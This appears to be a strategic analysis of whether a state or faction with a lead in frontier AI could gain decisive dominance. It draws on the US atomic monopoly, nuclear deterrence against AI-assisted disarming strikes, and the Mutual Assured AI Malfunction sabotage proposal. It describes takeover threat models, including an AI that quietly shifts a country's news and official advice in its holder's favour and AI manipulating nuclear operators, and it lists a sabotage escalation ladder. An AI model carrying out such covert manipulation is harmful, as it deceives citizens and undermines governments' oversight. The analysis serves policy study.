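Most evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, so *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other times and places. They include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. These systems repeatedly produced *hegemony*, in which one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. The theory predicts instead that threatened states will usually combine in time to prevent this.

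Balancing can work several times and then fail, as it did in ancient China. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* notes that rival states successfully resisted the kingdoms of Wei and Qi but failed to stop Qin, which conquered them all by 221 BCE. No state in Europe ever conquered all its rivals.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing fails. The most familiar is that every state gains when somebody stops the leader, but each would rather let others do it. Suppose six states face a leader and any four of them could stop it together. Two can stay out without weakening the coalition too much, so each state hopes to be one of the two. If the leader then buys off one more, only three are left and the coalition fails. States may also misjudge which rival is the real danger, and strengthen the next hegemon while they resist the last one. Rulers who want to copy a leader's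 army or administration may face resistance from powerful subjects who would lose from the reform. And if a leader can use its conquests to grow stronger, each success makes the next one easier, much as in Sytsma's model.

The editors offer these as hypotheses for the case studies to examine. Eight systems picked from outside modern Europe can't give a probability, but they are enough to refute the idea that balance is a universal law. A 2009 review, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concludes that only a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states push back but don't necessarily produce a balance. Even Europe's balance depended partly on powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, joining in against whichever state was strongest. If one actor led the whole world in AI, no outside powers would be left to join in.

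### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a sole holder of frontier AI is the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Assyria, Rome and Qin are weaker precedents because other states also had the technology of their day. Monteiro does not count those four years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces in Europe and Asia.

The United States also had fewer bombs during its monopoly than most people realised. The table gives the number of bombs in its stockpile, from figures the US government later declassified.

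| Year | US bombs | Relations with the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Moscow refuses Western demands over the governments of Romania and Bulgaria |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran; talks on international control of atomic energy stall |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists tighten their hold on Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take power in Czechoslovakia; the blockade of Berlin begins |
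| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends in May; the Soviet Union tests a bomb in August |

In the first years, crews kept the bombs in parts, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. In mid-1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

#### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban the bomb first, destroy all existing ones within three months, and leave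 inspection for later.

Each side was asking the other to make the first concession. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could still veto it in the Security Council.

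The United States did little to make its offer more attractive. It kept building bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific that July. But a better offer might have failed too, since in August 1945 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

#### What the monopoly achieved

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped that the atomic bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Vyacheslav Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. Over the next four years, despite the American monopoly, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments across most of eastern Europe.

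America's successes during its nuclear monopoly are hard to credit to the bomb. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946 after pressure at the United Nations and an Iranian promise of oil. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. During the Berlin blockade, Truman moved about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift that lasted through the winter kept the city supplied. The bomb may have made Stalin more careful about shooting at the transport planes. It may also have deterred an invasion of western Europe, but nobody has found good evidence that he was planning one.

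The atomic monopoly did let the United States protect its allies cheaply, with forces that shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Most of western Europe allied with the United States, founding NATO in April 1949, as one would expect from Levy and Thompson's findings. Britain joined too, but it did not want to depend entirely on the United States. It had secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, a few months after Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with other countries.

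#### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July, the Central Intelligence Agency had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected the atomic monopoly to last perhaps 20 years.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. But most of the effort went into obtaining uranium and plutonium, which spies could not supply. Soviet teams seized uranium in Germany, opened mines, and built reactors and processing plants with hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners. Soviet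 physicists also designed their own bomb, lighter and more powerful than the copy, and tested it in 1951. The monopoly would therefore probably have ended in the early 1950s even without spies.

Theft could end an AI monopoly sooner than it helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs's drawings of the bomb were useless to the Soviets without plutonium, but a thief who copies an AI model's parameters has the finished product and can run it immediately, given enough chips. A thief without the chips would be in roughly Stalin's position in 1945, when he had the design for a bomb he could not yet build.

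The end of an AI monopoly could also be much harder to detect. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft detected the Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it until they saw further intelligence. The institute expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligent AI. Rivals might not realise that they had to respond, and the leader might keep acting as if it had a monopoly after someone else had caught up.

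### Why the United States did not use its advantage

Some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb by force. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country got far. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In September 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that the Air Force could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. Truman adopted none of these ideas. NSC 68, a government policy review of April 1950, rejected a preventive attack on the grounds that it would probably not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

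One explanation for why the United States never used the bomb again is that it had too few. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not bring about surrender. This was a real limit, but Truman doesn't seem to have kept track of how many bombs there were in the early years. He was shocked when Lilienthal reported in April 1947 how few were ready. The United States also held back in the Korean War, though it had nearly 300 bombs at the start and more than 1,000 by the end. Scarcity is therefore a better explanation of why an attack in 1946 or 1947 would have failed than of why the United States never used the bomb again.

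This limit would only partly apply to AI. The holder can copy a finished model at almost no cost, but can run only as many copies as its computing power allows. It might be short of computing power at first, or need years to turn a capable model into working weapons and factories. The Modern War Institute thinks such delays could make AI take effect much more slowly than the bomb did. But a holder could start small, since even thirteen successful break-ins to military networks might be worth a great deal, whereas thirteen bombs couldn't defeat the Soviet Union.

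Soviet conventional strength and the fear of retaliation in Europe are hard to separate, because Stalin could not bomb American cities but the Red Army might have overrun much of western Europe in reply to an attack. The Harmon committee concluded that the planned bombing would not seriously hinder such an advance. The United States would have used up its bombs, killed millions of people and perhaps lost the allies it was trying to protect. This probably best explains why no president thought the country could win a preventive war without intolerable consequences, and it holds for 1949 as well as for 1946. An AI leader might be less constrained, because it might improve its cyberattacks, air defences and ground forces together, whereas the bomb could destroy cities but couldn't stop an army already on the move.

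Moral and political limits also restrained Truman. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission, and told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. A surprise attack on a recent ally would also have been difficult to justify to a public that had just been through a world war. These limits might not restrain an actor with advanced AI, because it could coerce others without visibly killing anyone. Disabling a rival's power grid for an hour, or secretly reading its government's messages, would not provoke the same horror as Hiroshima. The limits also depended on Truman having to answer to Congress and voters, which a faction that had seized control of an AI company would not have to do.

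The threat of retaliation is the limit on a leading state that is most likely to carry over to AI, and in one respect it is now stronger. During the American nuclear monopoly, Stalin could threaten only America's allies, but Russia and China can now destroy American cities with nuclear missiles. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear deterrence a key check even on states with far better technology than their rivals, provided AI does not undermine it.

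## Would nuclear weapons still restrain the sole holder?

A state has *second-strike capability* if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate hard enough that the attacker would regret having attacked. A state can have this capability without matching its rival in technology, wealth or number of warheads. When two states both have it, neither gains from striking first, a situation strategists call *mutual assured destruction*.

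Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the case for deterrence on 80,000 Hours. They follow the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who thought that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington can't push Moscow very far over its territory or its government's survival without risking nuclear war. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success coercing it.

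If these cases are a guide, even a leader that had outgrown the rest of the world could not dictate terms to a nuclear-armed state on matters that state considers vital. The leader might well get its way on lesser matters, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs.

### Who would have no deterrent

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others depend on an ally's weapons or have no nuclear protection. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) describes NATO as the only multinational alliance in which nuclear states extend their deterrent to the other members. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered Europe a "nuclear umbrella", according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. Such a promise is weaker than a country's own deterrent, since France would have to risk a nuclear attack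 on itself to defend another country.

States without nuclear weapons have some protection against nuclear blackmail. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who argue that such threats aren't credible even against a country that can't retaliate, because carrying them out would do the attacker too much political harm. The United States, for example, lost in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons. But a sole holder might not be as reluctant to use drones or cyberattacks against a small country.

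Other countries' nuclear weapons also do not protect people inside the holder's own country, and companies and opposition movements there have no nuclear deterrent of their own. If a faction used AI to take over the United States, Russia and China could still deter it from attacking them, but they would be very unlikely to risk a nuclear war to restore American elections.

Some of the nine nuclear states are more vulnerable than others. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its whole deterrent. Chinese submarines can't hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025), so China relies on land-based missiles to deter an American attack. Winter-Levy mentions a possible US missile defence system that would cost about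 $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### Why the deterrent would probably survive

According to Lalwani, an attacker could prevent a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy every weapon before launch, which strategists call a *splendid first strike*. It could also disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with all three but doubt that it would help enough.

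AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it unpredictably, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided under water. The attacker would also have to find all of them at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines.

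Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy concedes that picking vehicles out of masses of satellite images is the kind of work AI already does well, and that this could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender's best countermeasures are cheap and don't require frontier AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

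Command systems have a lot of redundancy. Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger a response if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks, which might at least delay a response. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 make that worry harder to dismiss, though nobody has publicly tied them to nuclear command.

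No attacker could rehearse any of this against the real target. A trial run of malware on another country's nuclear networks might look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of closely guarded secrets. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on the advice of an AI system that had never attempted the task.

### If 5 per cent of China's warheads survived

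The written summary of the episode, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, uses the example of 5 per cent of an arsenal surviving to show how little an almost perfect strike might achieve. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive such a strike. The Pentagon put the number in the "low 600s" through 2024, as *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) notes. A table published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives most of China's newer long-range warheads a probable yield of several hundred kilotons each, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

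Today's missile defences would stop some of the 30 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to the policy researcher Govind Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If it fired two interceptors at each of 14 warheads and one at each of the other 16, about ten warheads would get through, assuming that China used no decoys.

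That is probably too high, because the 600 include warheads that can't reach the United States. If only 15 of the survivors could, one or two would get past the same interceptors. Decoys would raise that number, and China is building more warheads. The US Defense Department expects it to have 1,000 by 2030, and 5 per cent of those would be 50.

Experts disagree about how much such numbers matter. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is close to useless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. But the US government has long aimed at *damage limitation*, because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way might be willing to threaten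 war even if a first strike would be far from perfect, and a rival who knew this might give in.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

In June 2026 Pimpale argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to do six things at once:

- stop the defender from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warhead lands
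- find and destroy its nuclear submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy all its silos, which takes almost a direct hit on each
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the *nuclear taboo*, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

Pimpale thinks that none of these is physically impossible and that deterrence has lasted because doing them at scale costs too much. For the last of these, he expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This assumes that the taboo depends mainly on the number of deaths, but a leader might also hesitate to be the first to use a nuclear weapon since 1945.

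The argument about cost rests on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the leader's cost to $100,000 per interceptor while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the leader. It could then build enough interceptors to stop any retaliatory force, so its first strike would no longer need to destroy all of the follower's missiles.

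This requires the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Pimpale's article predicts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

At today's accuracy of 55 per cent per interceptor, the leader would need six interceptors for a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. At $100,000 each, they would cost $600,000, still less than the missile. If the missile also released one convincing decoy, the cost would double to $1.2 million. Better interceptors would change these figures, and AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, though rivals would try to hide or falsify its training data.

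### How well the evidence supports cheaper weapons

Pimpale bases the fall in costs partly on the financial accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and delivering what they sell.

If AI did all the research and office work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, so their total spending would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require making production three to five times cheaper.

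Pimpale thinks that could happen, because production costs include a lot of engineers' time and the price of bought-in parts includes the supplier's research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand, partly because manufacturers have to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales. But a very large order would lower the price with or without AI, and a follower with good factories could place large orders too. Pimpale acknowledges that China has more industrial capacity than the United States.

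He also cites a study that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure measures how much AI could affect the work, not how much money it would save. This evidence makes a substantial fall in costs plausible, but a hundredfold fall is a guess.

### How well it supports finding submarines

Pimpale's evidence on submarines is narrower than his conclusion. Research has shown that satellite radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine under certain conditions, and he expects satellites with lasers to find stationary ones in clear weather. But he accepts that either method would reveal a submarine only temporarily, and that following it continuously would take underwater drones. Current drones don't operate well on their own. Winter-Levy adds that most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing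 their position, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

The physicist Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for the next 20 years and beyond. In a commentary for LawAI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib likewise doubt that AGI could get around the physical limits on how far engine noise carries through churning seawater.

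The Cold War gives Pimpale's argument some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale says the Navy could follow almost all of them by the 1980s, though Winter-Levy thinks it was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Either way, the Soviet Union was slow to fix a serious weakness in its nuclear deterrent.

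Forecasts based on past progress may also fail if AI makes research much faster. A paper from OpenAI describes a hypothetical in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have advanced by what once took about a century, and the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone to sea. The paper gives no evidence that progress will speed up that much. If it did, Stefanick's 20 years could shrink to two.

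### What the defender could do

A state that feared for its deterrent could build more silos, launchers and submarines. If it went from 600 warheads to 1,000, an attacker who wanted no more than 30 to survive would have to destroy 97 per cent of them instead of 95. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, until the leader could neutralise each new missile for less than it cost to build. The defender could also find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, which missile defences could not stop.

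Raising the alert level is quicker. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. If they dispersed the launchers and sent out more submarines, the attacker would have far more targets to find. Russia and China could also launch on warning of an attack, or let junior commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. Winter-Levy worries that such steps make accidents more likely. A state that kept its deterrent this way could therefore face a higher risk of unintended nuclear war.

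Pimpale's other two options are to narrow the gap in AI, by sabotage if necessary, and to negotiate limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that benefited only the follower. The leader might sign if it worried that a frightened rival would launch by mistake or attack before the new defences were ready.

### Amodei's two doubts

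Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for not relying on nuclear deterrence in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The first was that powerful AI might undermine the weapons themselves, by finding the submarines that carry them, manipulating the people who operate them, or attacking the satellites that detect launches. He argues that the stakes are too high to assume none of this is feasible, though he does not claim that any of it is.

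He also thinks that countermeasures in general would need comparably powerful AI. This may be right for cyberattacks and drones, but it seems wrong for mobile launchers, because nets and dummies would provide much of their protection.

Amodei's second doubt is that an actor might take over a country through AI surveillance and propaganda without there ever being a clear moment when a nuclear response was appropriate. This doubt would apply even if every submarine stayed hidden. Suppose a foreign company's AI handles much of a country's news, office work and official advice, and slowly shifts all of it in the holder's favour. No single step would justify destroying a city. By the time the government understood this, its own officials might no longer want to resist.

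Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power might get around nuclear deterrence, but thinks states have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed rivals with sanctions, cyberattacks or information campaigns. That record offers limited reassurance about Amodei's scenario, which depends on the target not noticing, whereas coercion works only if the target knows what the coercer wants. The record also predates AI that can hold a separate conversation with every citizen. Still, a nuclear-armed government that did notice could ban the foreign system or cut its connections, and its weapons would make it hard for the holder to prevent this by force. China already keeps most foreign AI services out, so the danger may be greater for open countries that buy their AI abroad.

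### What a decisive advantage would require

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a strict definition of decisive strategic advantage from a forthcoming paper by Coates. A state has this advantage only if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. To get there, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Patell and Guest, citing Coates among others, say this would require a set of demanding technical conditions. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them.

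The harm an attacker should expect depends on how many of the defender's weapons survive, how many of those the defender can launch, how many get past the attacker's defences, and how much damage each one does. Suppose the attacker believes that 5 per cent of the defender's 600 warheads would survive, that a cyberattack would block half of the launches, and that its defences would intercept 90 per cent of the rest. It would expect one or two warheads to explode on its territory. If 10 per cent survived, the cyberattack failed and the defences stopped only 80 per cent, 12 would explode. Each estimate would have been wrong by a factor of two, which is a small error for a system that nobody has used in a real war.

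*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple model of how certain an attacker has to be. Let V be the value the attacker places on disarming its rival, D the damage if the rival retaliates, I the cost of the attempt, and π the probability that the strike succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that

π > (D + I) / (V + D)

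If I is negligible and retaliation would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the attacker must be more than 99 per cent sure of success. If missile defences cut the damage to ten times the value of success, 91 per cent is enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani require the attacker to be nearly certain, whereas Pimpale expects defences to make a strike that misses some weapons tolerable, so the two sides can agree about submarines and still disagree about deterrence. The model also assumes that waiting is safe. A leader who expected to be attacked, or to lose the advantage within a year, might accept worse odds.

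How quickly defenders adapt matters as much. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that states will protect their deterrents and can usually do so cheaply, but they accept that a very fast improvement in AI could leave those deterrents vulnerable before anyone responded. Pimpale expects the leader's AI to overcome each new countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next. That seems more likely for sensors and software than for tunnels or extra trucks.

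The time needed to build hardware slows both sides. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. That is several times longer than the current American lead over China, which is four to eight months, so the United States would have to widen its lead or turn it into weapons much faster. Rivals would also see thousands of new satellites and interceptors being deployed.

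Rivals would not see a better program for analysing the images and signals that the United States already collects, because it would need no new satellites. Such a program would be most useful against mobile launchers, on which China depends heavily. China might still be able to launch the missiles in its silos before they were hit, and the attacker still could not rehearse the strike. But if China learned of the breakthrough late, it might not have time to prepare even simple countermeasures such as netting and dummy launchers.

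## Can rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage?

A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent could also try to disable the leader's AI project before it produced anything decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

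### The threat and the ladder

Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The state may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and losing control would endanger the rivals as well as the state itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find both outcomes intolerable and to sabotage the project before it is complete. A state that foresees this sabotage has little reason to start the project.

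Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop the project from succeeding, so they don't need forces that could survive a first strike. The difference matters because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, nobody could credibly threaten to retaliate against a state whose AI already dominated every field. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the threat can work even if the victim would never learn who was behind the sabotage.

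Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on a ladder, from mildest to most severe:

1. espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where
2. covert sabotage, which spoils the training of a model without revealing that anyone has attacked it
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

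They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI powers. Large data centres are easy to find, and missiles can reach any that stand above ground. Burying one deep enough to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

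This shows that AI projects are vulnerable, but not that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier AI companies plan for an *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly discussed the benefits of such a recursion, which is exactly what MAIM is meant to discourage. Hendrycks and colleagues do accept that deterrence requires each side to know about the other's readiness to attack.

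Much of their proposal is therefore about making the standoff clearer and safer. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions. They would put large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they needed missiles less. They would also keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Inspectors would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. These inspectors might be AI systems that reported only whether a site was obeying the rules.

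The most unusual measure is an understanding not to fortify AI projects. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will delay superintelligence long enough to set up proper inspection, but they don't expect it to last for decades.

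### Why a state may attack when both sides would prefer a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always a deal both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why they may fight anyway, even if neither misjudges the other's strength or intentions.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight now, the declining state can expect to win 0.4 and the rising state 0.6, but each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, leaving them with 0.3 and 0.5. If the declining state waits until its rival has superintelligence, it can expect only 0.05. The rising state could promise to give it 0.3 later, which would leave the declining state as well off as fighting and the rising state with 0.7. But once the rising state has superintelligence, it can hand over 0.05 and keep 0.95, so it has no reason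 to honour the promise. The declining state knows this in advance, so it attacks.

Paying in advance may not solve the problem, because the rising state can't hand over more than there is to divide today, while the declining state expects to lose out every year afterward. Powell finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has more time to compensate its rival while the rival can still enforce the payments.

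In the simplest version of Powell's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once, by an amount Δ, and a war destroys a fraction d of the stake. The rising state would still like to avoid that destruction after the shift, which gives the declining state some bargaining power, so a small shift isn't enough to cause a war. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

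Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the stake or more, as a nuclear war presumably would, no shift is large enough, because the rival's chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. But if an attack would destroy only 5 per cent of the stake, a shift of just over five points is enough for the declining state to attack.

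Attacks should therefore be more tempting as long as sabotage stays cheap. The model also assumes that fighting settles the matter for good, but sabotaging a training run may delay the rival by only a few months.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a related result from work with Alexandre Debs. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, the state would expect them to attack to stop it and would not invest, so there would be no war. War therefore requires some doubt about what the other side is doing. The reasoning behind MAIM is similar, so MAIM depends heavily on how well states can observe each other's AI projects.

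### Could a rival see the bid coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could observe each other's AI progress well enough for threats of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but AI also improves through better algorithms, model designs and ways of using data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. Rivals would also have to watch many laboratories, since at least a dozen in the United States were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote.

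Rivals could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might not notice a new kind of model until it was too late.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose that five in every hundred suspicious projects are real bids, and that an agency recognises 90 per cent of them but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. About nine or ten of its 14 alarms would be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

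Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this difficulty comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states would spy on each other and consider attacking anyway, they argue, and inspections would at least give them better information. That is a fair answer if both sides accept inspections. A state with a large secret lead would have the most to lose from them, though refusing would look suspicious. Arnold adds that inspection by AI depends on tools that don't yet exist, and that a spy sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

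Even with good information, a government would have to decide how much progress is too much. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of an intelligence recursion is such a point. They also think a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have indicated, without giving a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

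The comparison with the grid is loose, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas the automation of research happens gradually inside a company. At Google DeepMind, a small share of code changes need little human involvement. That plainly isn't a recursion, but nobody has said whether 50 or 90 per cent would be.

A recursion might also move too fast for anyone to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line. An earlier line would give them more time to respond but also catch more harmless projects.

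### Would the threat stop a determined leader?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think the threat isn't credible. As Mazarr puts it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury, and that most laboratories have lax security.

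The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry would take a war, but stopping one training run might take far less. The attacker has an advantage in this narrower task, as Mueller describes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI projects offer many points of attack, and protecting most of them achieves little if the attacker can choose an unprotected one. Some attacks would also cost so little that they'd be worth trying even with a small chance of success.

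Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the project costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is better than one in ten, so rivals would need a more than 90 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter the state.

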